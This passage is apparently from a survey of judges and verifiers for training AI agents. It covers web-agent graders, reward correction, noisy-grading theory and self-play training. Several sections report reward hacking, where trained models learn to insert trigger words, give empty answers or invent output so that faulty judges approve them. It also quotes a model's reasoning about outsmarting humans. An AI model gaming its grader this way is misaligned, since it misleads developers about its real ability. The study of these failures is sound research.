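In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested judges on two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. Like PAE's evaluator, the WebVoyager judge uses one model to give a single verdict based on the screenshots and the final answer. WebJudge first selects the screenshots most relevant to the task. The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built, divides the work into many smaller judgments. The table gives results for the first set (140 attempts), then the second (106 attempts).

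| Judge | Underlying model | Failures it approved | Successes it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

The difference matters most when an agent is weak. If an agent succeeds on 15% of its tasks, the error rates from the second set imply that only about 21% of the attempts the original WebVoyager judge approved would be real successes, compared with about 60% for the Universal Verifier.

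A newer model made the two older judges stricter, but they also rejected more successful attempts. The Universal Verifier's advantage comes largely from its procedure. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that what the agent did can't influence them. It then scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, examines the best evidence for each, and checks for side effects such as an unwanted purchase. Grading a typical attempt with 47 screenshots takes 65 calls to a model.

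Early versions of this verifier added requirements that were not in the task, much as PAE's function evaluator had. When the task was to find a live music event and songs by the artists, the criteria also included ticket information and links. Rosset and colleagues call these "phantom criteria" and reduced them by instructing the model to include only what the task requires.

The WebVoyager judge's false positive rates look much worse than PAE's 8.6% disagreement rate, partly because a false positive rate covers only failed attempts, while PAE's figure covers all attempts. Fara-7B is also much more capable than PAE's agents, and a capable agent's failures are probably harder to spot.

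People miss such failures too. In the second set, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions, because the agent had applied all the right filters. The verifier found a cheaper car in the same results. Some annotators may have deferred to a detailed explanation. But Rosset and colleagues also rechecked 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's experts had marked as successes, and rejected eight. The Universal Verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, which is probably near the limit of what this kind of test can measure.

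### Web agents in 2026

Small open agents now do far better than PAE's. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4B model with GRPO on live websites. The model scored 74.1% on a version of WebVoyager, 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web, which has longer tasks, and 64.0% on the shopping benchmark DeepShop. GPT-5, which is no longer among the leading models, scored 90.6%, 57.7% and 49.1% on the same benchmarks.

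These scores also depend on the judges. When Rosset and colleagues graded WebVoyager attempts with the Universal Verifier, GPT-5's success rate fell from 90.6% to 71.0% and Fara-7B's fell from 74.6% to 37.9%. The Universal Verifier rejects many real successes, so the lower figures may be too low, but that doesn't fully explain a drop as large as Fara-7B's. Some of the apparent progress since PAE may therefore come from lenient grading.

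The supply of tasks has also grown. *WebGym* (2026) combines ten existing collections into about 292,000 training tasks on 127,645 websites. Yang, Wu and colleagues needed only about 2,200 of these tasks for reinforcement learning, after removing near-duplicates, unstable websites and tasks that overlapped with their tests.

OpenWebRL still starts from a stronger model's demonstrations, but it uses only 412, compared with PAE's 11,220. The open model Qwen3-VL-235B produced them, and GPT-4.1 selected the successful ones. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate on the hardest Online-Mind2Web tasks by 22.3 percentage points with these demonstrations and by only 2.3 points without them. A larger, less carefully selected set of 1,900 demonstrations led to a worse final agent. A few good demonstrations seem to be enough to start reinforcement learning, and too much imitation may make the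 agent harder to improve.

GPT-4.1 also judged the attempts during training, at a cost of about $545 per run. To avoid this cost, the researchers trained an 8B judge on 12,500 attempts that GPT-4.1 had graded. The agent averaged 68.3% across the three benchmarks when trained with this judge, compared with 68.4% with GPT-4.1. The 8B judge matched GPT-4.1's verdict on 89.8% of 500 other attempts, but this doesn't show how often it would agree with people.

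Qwen3-VL-8B did not work as a judge without this extra training. The agent's training reward rose higher than with the other judges, but its success rate on the test tasks was much lower, a clear case of reward hacking. An older, weaker Qwen model was good enough as the judge in PAE. Neither study explains the difference, but a more capable agent may find more ways to look successful, and training with GRPO may lead an agent to exploit a judge's mistakes more than simple imitation does.

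## What grading errors do to training: desktop agents and experiments with planted errors

A judge that often misgrades attempts can still improve an agent, as PAE's evaluator did, but other judges can make an agent worse. The result depends on how many errors the judge makes, which attempts it misgrades, and whether the agent can learn to produce more of those attempts.

### Desktop agents and a corrected reward

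Sumyk and Kosovan trained UI-TARS, a desktop agent that clicks, types, scrolls and drags based on screenshots, using a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, as the judge. The judge receives only the instruction and the final screenshot, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. It can therefore miss a success that leaves little trace on the screen, or approve a failed attempt whose final screen looks right.

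They treat each verdict as a noisy measurement. Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of failed attempts that the judge approves, and g the false-negative rate, the share of successful attempts that it rejects. Failed attempts then receive an average verdict of f, and successful ones an average of 1 − g. If r is the true outcome (1 or 0), both cases fit one formula:

average verdict = f + (1 − f − g)·r

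Solving for r gives the corrected reward for a verdict v:

corrected reward = (v − f) / (1 − f − g)

This only works if the denominator is positive, which means that the judge approves a larger share of successes than of failures.

Suppose f is 20% and g is 10%. The denominator is 0.7, so an approved attempt earns (1 − 0.2)/0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one earns (0 − 0.2)/0.7 = −0.29. A real success earns 1.14 nine times out of ten and −0.29 otherwise, which averages to 1. A real failure earns 1.14 one time in five and −0.29 otherwise, which averages to 0. The corrected reward is therefore right on average, although a failure that the judge approves by mistake now earns 1.14 instead of 1.

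To measure f and g, Sumyk and Kosovan set aside 20 of the 60 tasks they wrote for each of 42 applications on each operating system, or 840 tasks per system. They compared the judge's verdicts on these tasks with ground-truth success labels. The agent never trains on those labels directly, but they affect its reward through the two error rates for each operating system. If people supplied the labels, as seems likely, only the runs with uncorrected verdicts strictly meet the definition of supervision-free training.

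The final tests also used ground-truth outcomes, so an agent could not raise its score by fooling the judge. The table gives success rates on one benchmark for each operating system.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw verdicts, one model for all systems | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Corrected rewards, one model for all systems | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
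| Raw verdicts, a model for each system | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected rewards, a model for each system | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

With a separate model for each system, raw verdicts added 7.5 percentage points on average, and the correction added another 5.1.

### Why would rescaling a reward help?

The correction gives every approved attempt one fixed reward and every rejected attempt another. It contains no information about which verdicts are wrong, so it's not obvious why it should help.

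GRPO would cancel this correction completely. If the judge approves two of eight attempts, the raw rewards give each approved attempt an advantage of +1.73. The corrected rewards have a different mean and a standard deviation 1.43 times as large, but after normalisation the advantage is again +1.73. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, points out that developers who want to correct GRPO therefore have to do so after it has normalised the rewards within the group.

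Sumyk and Kosovan used proximal policy optimization instead of GRPO. Once its second network has learned the new average reward, the shift has no effect. Only the factor of 1.43 in the example still matters, and it acts much like a higher learning rate. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that shifting and rescaling rewards does not change this kind of training in expectation, but note that in practice its stability can depend on the scale.

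The correction has a clearer purpose when one model trains on all three systems, because the judge's error rates differ between them and the correction changes how much each system counts. But it added only 1.4 to 2.0 points in that setting. With separate models, where the correction is just a constant shift and rescaling, it added 5.4 points on macOS and 8.5 on Windows. None of the runs combined raw verdicts with a higher learning rate, and the results have no error bars, so the extra gain from the correction could be due to larger updates or to chance. The experiment is still good evidence that a noisy judge can train desktop agents.

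### When random errors slow, stop or reverse learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what grading errors do to GRPO when they are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the attempt succeeded. The key quantity is Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate:

J = (1 − g) − f

This is also the denominator of the corrected reward. Under GRPO, the average advantage of a successful attempt exceeds that of a failed one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards the judge gives. If p is the agent's true chance of success at a task and η is the learning rate, p changes over training at the rate

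dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, once because the agent can compare successes with failures only if both occur, and once because a probability near 0 or 1 changes little in any single update.

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the agent improves if J is above zero. If J is zero, the judge approves successes and failures at the same rate, and the agent learns nothing on average. If J is below zero, the judge approves failures at a higher rate than successes, and the agent gets worse.

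With f at 20% and g at 10%, J is 0.7. By this equation, an agent that succeeds half the time learns about 70% as fast as it would with a perfect judge. Grading errors slow learning most on hard tasks. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time learns only 47% as fast as it would with a perfect judge, because false positives among its many failures add to σ.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3B Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the test results at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt. The table shows its average score over five runs of 1,410 updates each.

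| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results change direction at J = 0, as the theory predicts. The fall to 0.2% is surprisingly large for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that truncation may have contributed, because a failing model may write longer answers and the training software gave no reward to answers over the length limit.

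False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J of 0.3, which the equation can also explain. When the agent rarely succeeds and the judge never approves a failure, rewards are rare, so σ is small and each reward has a large effect. According to the equation, an agent with a 12.8% success rate learns about 2.3 times as fast with the 70% false-negative rate as with the 70% false-positive rate. Once the agent succeeds more than half the time, it learns faster with the false positives. A strict judge is therefore better for a weak agent, at least when errors are random.

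Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast an agent learns but not where it ends up, so an agent with a noisy judge should eventually catch up if J is positive. Their runs were too short to confirm this, and the noisy runs were still behind when training ended. Gupta and Joshi's survey also includes a counterexample from Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for a random share of mathematics questions. With rewards flipped for 40% of questions, a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4.

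The theory also changes when training includes the KL penalty, which pulls the agent towards its starting model. Random errors weaken the reward signal but not this pull. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the agent then settles at a lower accuracy than it would with correct rewards, however long training lasts. Rescaling helps here because it restores the balance between the reward and the penalty, though in their equation a weaker penalty would do the same. They estimated the error rates of existing reward models and corrected for them, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. Sumyk and Kosovan's stated objective has no KL penalty, so this effect doesn't explain their result.

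### Flipping one grade or a whole group

Even when errors are random, J doesn't measure how they are grouped. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8B Qwen model on short Python problems with three tests each, where the reward is the share of tests passed. They flipped 10% of the results. J is 0.8 whether they reversed every result in a group of attempts at the same problem, the results of individual attempts, or the results of individual tests.

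Without errors, the model's best validation score averaged 0.900. With whole groups reversed it averaged 0.891, with individual attempts reversed 0.864, and with individual tests reversed 0.854. The last two figures come from only two runs each, but there is a good reason to expect the difference. Reversing a whole group turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is

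(1 − q)·A + q·(−A) = (1 − 2q)·A

When 20% of grades are flipped, the training signal is 60% as strong but still points in the right direction. Flipping one attempt's grade changes how it compares with the others in its group, and a failure wrongly marked as a pass gets a large advantage when the rest of the group failed. If all the grades in a group of failures are flipped, the rewards are still equal, so the mistake has no effect.

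With whole-group errors, scores late in training stayed within one percentage point of the error-free average at tested rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, but fell substantially at 40% and above. The confidence interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the true loss could be larger than the measured one. The model also still received a correct penalty when its code wasn't in the required format, so some of what it learned didn't depend on the noisy tests.

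The result is less reassuring when a model does the grading. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a judge that read the code and predicted which tests it would pass. Training with a 30B judge reached a best score of 0.871. With a 4B judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges approved more than 90% of correct results, but the 4B judge's approvals were more often wrong. The experiment had only one run per judge and doesn't show exactly what went wrong. But a rising reward and a falling true score would be expected if the model being trained had learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts.

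### Errors that an agent can learn to trigger

An error is systematic if it depends on something in the task or the answer, such as a format or a keyword. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the agent can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The agent can't learn to trigger random errors. Their rate stays the same throughout training, while the rate of systematic errors can rise or fall as the agent changes.

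In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted both kinds of error in an arithmetic checker. The models had to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer, so the researchers could give the models faulty rewards and still track their true accuracy. The table shows accuracy on new problems for two models, which started at 20.6% and 16.2%.

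| Planted error | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

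Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still well behind after 500 updates when the checker rejected half its correct answers. Systematic false negatives also caused delays. When the checker rejected a common format, the models stopped using it and then learned the arithmetic. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so almost no answers earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the task itself. But systematic false negatives delay learning, rather than block it, only when the agent can find a way around them. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the agent gets no reward to learn from in that subject.

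Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers, the models learned to give them. By about the 50th update, nearly every attempt earned a reward, so every advantage was close to zero, and accuracy stopped rising well short of what the models could have reached. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect, because the models put it at the start of an otherwise normal solution.

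"Python" led to collapse because the models began to write Python-like code followed by invented output, rather than just inserting the word into a good solution. Suppose three of four attempts do this and earn a reward, while the fourth does a real calculation but makes a small error. The fourth gets an advantage of −1.73, and the other three get +0.58 each. Even a correct calculation would earn no more than the invented answers. Training therefore removes the practice of really calculating, along with its occasional errors.

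Rad and colleagues' theory does not cover this collapse. The faulty checker accepted every correct answer, so its true-positive rate was 100% and J could never fall below zero. By their equation, the model should have improved, or at worst stopped learning. But the equation assumes that all failed attempts are equally likely to earn a reward, and here some earned one every time. Gupta and Joshi note that no comparable theory exists yet for errors that an agent can exploit.

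The checker's initial error rate was also a poor predictor of training results. Egashira and colleagues restricted the checker that accepted approximate answers to those on one side of the correct answer. It accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because errors on both sides keep the model's guesses centred on the correct answer, while one-sided errors push them consistently too high or too low.

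### Which triggers do the most damage

To find out why one word causes a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured two things before training. One was how often a phrase appeared in the model's answers. The other was its conditional advantage:

C = the average true advantage of the answers that contain the phrase

A positive C means that answers with the phrase tend to be better than the model's other answers to the same question. The researchers then trained OLMo 51 times, choosing a different three-word phrase for each run and using a checker that accepted any answer containing it. Four of the phrases show the range of results.

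| Phrase | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that accompany good answers caused a plateau whether they were common or rare. As the model learned to answer correctly, it used them more, until the checker approved nearly everything. The effect of phrases that accompany bad answers depended on how common they were. "Let me verify" was rare enough that the model learned to solve the problems before training reinforced the phrase, and the phrase disappeared. "Reason step by", which comes from the prompt, was common enough for training to reinforce it before the model had learned much arithmetic. The model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

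A trigger can also harm one model's training but not another's. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" while training on this task, so it never triggered the error and learned almost as if the checker were perfect. But it did collapse with most of the checkers that accepted approximate answers. It could already get close to the right answer, so improving earned it little extra reward.

These measurements are more useful for explaining the results than for predicting them. To calculate C, a developer has to know the trigger and have correct answers to compare with, and someone who knew the trigger would normally fix the checker instead. All the phrases started at a frequency between 5% and 15%, so the experiment doesn't show how rare a phrase must be to be safe.

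### How often a trusted check was needed

Egashira and colleagues then alternated the faulty checker with a correct one. When one update in ten used the correct checker, training that had previously plateaued was only delayed. With "python", the model still collapsed under this mix, but more slowly. Using the correct checker for every second update prevented the collapse.

Even then, the models usually kept the trigger. They learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the faulty checker approved almost every attempt and stopped influencing training. Nearly all later learning came from updates that used the correct checker.

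Making the trigger less reliable helped too. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 updates. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than normal. This is probably because correct answers always earned a reward, so they became the better choice as the models improved.

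The same broad pattern appeared with a 32B model and with two other training algorithms. But all of these experiments used arithmetic with a single final answer. An agent that works through dozens of screens has more chances to find something its judge wrongly accepts, and if it also sets its own tasks, grading errors can affect those tasks too. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how such errors affect training when the grader has to check an agent's work over many steps. Sumyk and Kosovan's experiment is close to such a study, but it didn't vary the judge's errors.

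### Leaky tests and exploited judges

Planted errors are easy to study, but they may be easier to exploit than the errors in real graders. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared two sets of tests for the same Python problems. The original set has about three tests per problem and lets some wrong programs through, while the larger set has about 105 per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5B Qwen coding model five times with each set, for 400 updates each time, and scored all the trained models on new problems with the larger set.

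Rewards were 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests, but the models trained on them did only 0.20 points worse on the new problems, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on that gap. Zhang checked all 2,821 attempts that passed the original tests and failed the larger set. About 48% were wrong, and most of the others were acceptable programs that the larger set rejected unfairly or for technical reasons.

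These errors were systematic, since a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. But the share of rewards that went to such programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The result probably differs from "python" because each wrong program passes the tests for only one problem, so the model can't learn a single trick that works everywhere. The share didn't grow with two other small models either, though Zhang cautions that larger models or longer training could give a different result.

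Developers can find this kind of error before training with little compute. Zhang took 16 solutions to each problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. On the problems where this happened, 46% of the rewards during training went to programs that failed the larger set, compared with 2% on the other problems. The method needs a second, stricter set of tests.

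Model judges are more likely to have a weakness that an agent can exploit on every task. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which the judge tended to approve answers that opened with a stock phrase. By the end of training, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, by Li, Wu and Liu, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. The other five runs used the same kind of judge, so whether an agent finds a weakness can depend partly on luck, and a single successful run is not good evidence that a judge is safe.

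Li, Wu and Liu then trained the judge to reject the tricks they had found. This prevented the collapses, but a new search found other tricks that the improved judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time. KataGo similarly learned to handle each attack and then lost to a variation.

### Judges that become less accurate as the agent improves

Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy on an untrained agent's attempts. Training changes those attempts, and better agents tend to make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Yefan Zhou and colleagues in which a model judged answers without seeing the correct ones. The judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. That experiment compared different models. Mahmoud and colleagues studied changes during training, using a judge that checked medical answers against a list of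 criteria. As training went on, the agent got credit for criteria it had not met before. With a weak judge, the undeserved share of this new credit rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

This is a problem for corrected rewards, which rely on error rates measured earlier. Suppose the judge's false-positive rate rises from 20% to 50% during training, while the correction still uses 20%. A failed attempt then earns an average of (0.5 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.43 instead of 0. J also falls from 0.7 to 0.4, so the agent learns more slowly than the developer expects.

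Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that their judge's error rates may change as the agent improves, and suggest estimating them separately for different types of task. In *Audit-First VAPO*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose a method that remeasures the risk of harmful updates whenever the agent's attempts or the judge change, but each new measurement needs a fresh set of trusted labels.

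## Absolute Zero: coding problems set by the model and checked by running the code

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on coding problems that it set for itself, using a Python interpreter to check its answers. The interpreter runs every program by the same rules, whereas a model judge can become less reliable as the agent improves. People supplied the interpreter, the prompts, a pretrained model and one trivial example program, but no other problems and no answers.

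### One program, three kinds of question

Every task starts with a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. Suppose the model, acting as proposer, writes a program that multiplies the odd numbers in a list and adds up the digits of the result, and chooses the input [3, 4, 5, 7]. The proposer doesn't have to work out the output, because the interpreter runs the program and returns it. Here the output is 6, since 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 and 1 + 0 + 5 = 6.

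The same model then acts as solver. Hiding a different part of the task gives a different kind of question.

| Question | What the solver sees | What it must supply | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [3, 4, 5, 7] | The output | 6 |
| Abduction | The program and 6 | An input | Any input that gives 6, such as [15] |
| Induction | Some input-output pairs and a short description | The program | A program that also works on hidden pairs |

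For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description for it. The solver sees only some of the resulting input-output pairs and is tested on the rest, so it can't pass by listing the cases it was shown.

The data gate automatically checks that a program runs without an error, returns something, and gives the same output on two runs. It also rejects programs that use certain Python modules, including those for random numbers and the current time. Researchers have since tested what happens without a validity filter.

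The one example program returns its input. Valid tasks go into a collection. When the proposer writes a new deduction or abduction task, its prompt includes six earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

### Rewarding tasks that are hard but solvable

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. To score the proposer, the system has the model attempt each new task eight times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

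1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

If the solver gets the example above right in two of eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.75. The reward would be 0.875 for one success, 0.125 for seven, and zero if all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed.

With only eight attempts, a very hard task often looks impossible. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the proposer's average reward is

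(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

This peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26%. A task with a 5% success rate earns only 0.29 on average.

One update trains the model in both roles. Absolute Zero compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of question, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same task. Suppose the proposer's deduction tasks earn 0.35 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The example task then has an advantage of (0.75 − 0.35)/0.3 = +1.33, so the model becomes more likely to write tasks like it. Once the solver gets such tasks right seven times in eight, their advantage falls to −0.75 if the average hasn't changed, and the model becomes less likely to write them.

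### Comparison with human-made problems

Zhao and colleagues compared their models with others trained by reinforcement learning on problems that people had collected. All the models in the table are 7B versions of Qwen2.5. The code score averages three benchmarks, and the mathematics score averages six.

| Training | Starting version | Human-made problems | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
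| None | Base | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| None | Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Base | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1 | Instruct | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| AceCoder (rule-based reward) | Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Absolute Zero | Base | None | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Absolute Zero | Coder | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

An Absolute Zero model has the highest average, but it started from the Coder version, while its closest rival, Open-Reasoner-Zero, started from Base. When both started from Base, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained on human-made problems, averaged 48.6. Absolute Zero, which used none, averaged 46.8, only 1.8 points lower.

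Absolute Zero trained the Coder model only on coding problems, yet raised its mathematics score by 15.2 points. The models trained on human-made coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. The benefit depends heavily on the starting model. The average score rose by 5.7 points for a 3B Coder model and 13.2 for a 14B one. For Llama 3.1 8B it rose by only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 that model gained from human-made problems.

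Zhao and colleagues also tested the Base model with parts of the method removed. The average fell from 46.8 to 43.3 with deduction questions alone, to 43.8 when the proposer no longer saw earlier tasks, and to 45.4 when the proposer was not trained. Training the proposer therefore accounts for only 1.4 of the 7 points gained over the starting model, and a gap that small could be due to chance, since each version has only one score.

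The Llama model sometimes produced worrying reasoning during training. In one case it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and say that such systems still need oversight. The reward did nothing to discourage such reasoning, because the interpreter checked only the final answers. A few strange passages don't show that the model had acquired a dangerous goal. Showing that would take safety tests like those other researchers have since run on self-trained models.

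### Agents that write their own tests

Absolute Zero's model gives one answer to each question, whereas an agent might have to look up an order, ask the customer something and then change a database. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had the proposer write a program to check each multi-step task like this. A similar method, PAE's function evaluator, had failed because the model often invented the criterion for success.

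The Self-Challenging proposer first explores the environment with the available tools, then writes an instruction, a checking program, an example solution and three failure cases. The data gate runs the code and keeps the task only if the checking program accepts the solution and rejects every failure case. With Llama 3.1 8B as proposer, 5.2% of tasks passed.

To find out what each requirement contributed, one researcher read 50 attempts at tasks from each version of the filter. When the filter required only a checking program that ran, 47.7% of tasks passed, but many were impossible, such as returning an order that didn't exist. Also requiring a working solution cut the pass rate to 9.5% and removed many of the impossible tasks, but it increased false positives. A checking program that accepts almost anything also accepts the example solution, so lenient programs were more likely to pass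 the filter, including some that accepted attempts in which the agent had done nothing.

Adding the failure cases eliminated false positives from the sample, although with only 50 attempts the true rate could still be several percent. Many false negatives remained. For example, one instruction was to return "one of my latest orders", but the checking program accepted only one particular order.

The same 8B model practised on 800 of its own tasks by imitating its successful attempts. Its average success rate on separate tests in four environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. PAE's method, with the same small model as proposer and judge, reached only 12.9%. Most of the gain came from web browsing, where success rose from 16.2% to 44.9%, while flight booking improved only from 2.5% to 4.2%. The proposer wasn't trained, so the tasks didn't adapt to the solver.

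### Planting bugs and repairing them

Self-play SWE-RL takes its tasks from real software. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave a 32B coding model from Meta a sandbox containing a software project. The model had to work out how to run the project's tests. As proposer, it planted a bug and then deleted or weakened the tests that would reveal it. As solver, it saw what had been removed from the tests and had to repair the code so that the original tests passed.

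The data gate checks that the chosen tests pass on the original code and that some fail once the bug is in place. It also restores each damaged file separately and rejects the task if restoring any one of them doesn't fix at least one failing test, because that file wasn't a necessary part of the bug. Before grading a repair, the system puts the original test files back, so the solver gains nothing by editing them. It also deletes the project's change history so the solver can't look up the correct code there.

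When the model fails to repair a program, its broken code can become a new task. The bugs in that code resemble a programmer's real mistakes more than missing blocks of code do.

The proposer's reward is −1 for an invalid bug, −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver always or never repairs, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is the fraction of the solver's attempts that repair the bug. For valid bugs, this is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so with eight attempts the expected reward is again highest when each attempt has about a 26% chance of success.

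Training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The model also beat a version trained on the same projects with human-written issue descriptions and tests. Wei and colleagues put the typical error in comparisons on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points. The benchmark's issues are written in ordinary language, unlike the self-play tasks, so the model hadn't simply learned the format of the test.

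Rewarding the proposer for difficulty, rather than just for producing valid bugs, made almost no difference to how well the model did. The model did worse when it practised only on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs. New tasks from the current model seem to matter more here than a carefully tuned reward for the proposer.

The prompt also affected how well training worked. When the researchers simply asked for a bug, the proposer tended to change a single line, such as by setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and training was least effective. Training worked better when they told the proposer to remove large pieces of code, and best when some prompts also told it to undo past changes from the project's history. The model trained without human-written tasks, but people had written the projects, their tests and the history that the best prompts used.

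### Checkpoints for long tasks

On a long task, an agent may fail every attempt and learn nothing, even if some attempts get much further than others. In *Explorer-Zero* (October 2026), Liu, Belli and colleagues turned the proposer's own steps into partial rewards.

The proposer explores the environment, announces a task and then carries it out. The system saves the state of the environment after each subtask and uses the final state as the target. The proposer has already reached that state, so the solver can reach it too. The solver starts from the same point and sees only the instruction. It earns a reward of 1 if it matches the final state, and otherwise a reward equal to the share of saved subtasks it completed.

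Suppose all eight attempts fail, but two of them complete one of two subtasks. Those two receive a reward of 0.5 each, and the others receive 0. GRPO gives the two partial successes an advantage of +1.73 and the rest −0.58, the same values as if the two had completed both subtasks.

The proposer's difficulty reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. The proposer is also rewarded for declaring subtasks and using varied actions. This could encourage padding, so the data gate rejects tasks with redundant subtasks. On AppWorld, a set of simulated phone-style apps, the proposer spent a larger share of its steps on actions that contributed to the final task when it used subtasks than when it didn't.

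The table gives success rates on separate benchmark tasks. The results for the household tasks in ALFWorld and the experiments in ScienceWorld are from a 4B model, and those for AppWorld are from a 30B model.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-made tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
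| Explorer-Zero, then human-made tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

Training on human-made tasks gave better results than self-play, but the gap on AppWorld was only 3 points. Combining the two did best, but it took 200 more training steps than human-made tasks alone, so longer training may explain part of the gain.

Exploration was essential in ScienceWorld. Success fell to 4.8%, below the untrained model's rate, when the proposer wrote tasks without exploring and the solver's most common final state served as the target. With exploration but no subtasks, success was 24.7%.

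### Hard problems that teach nothing

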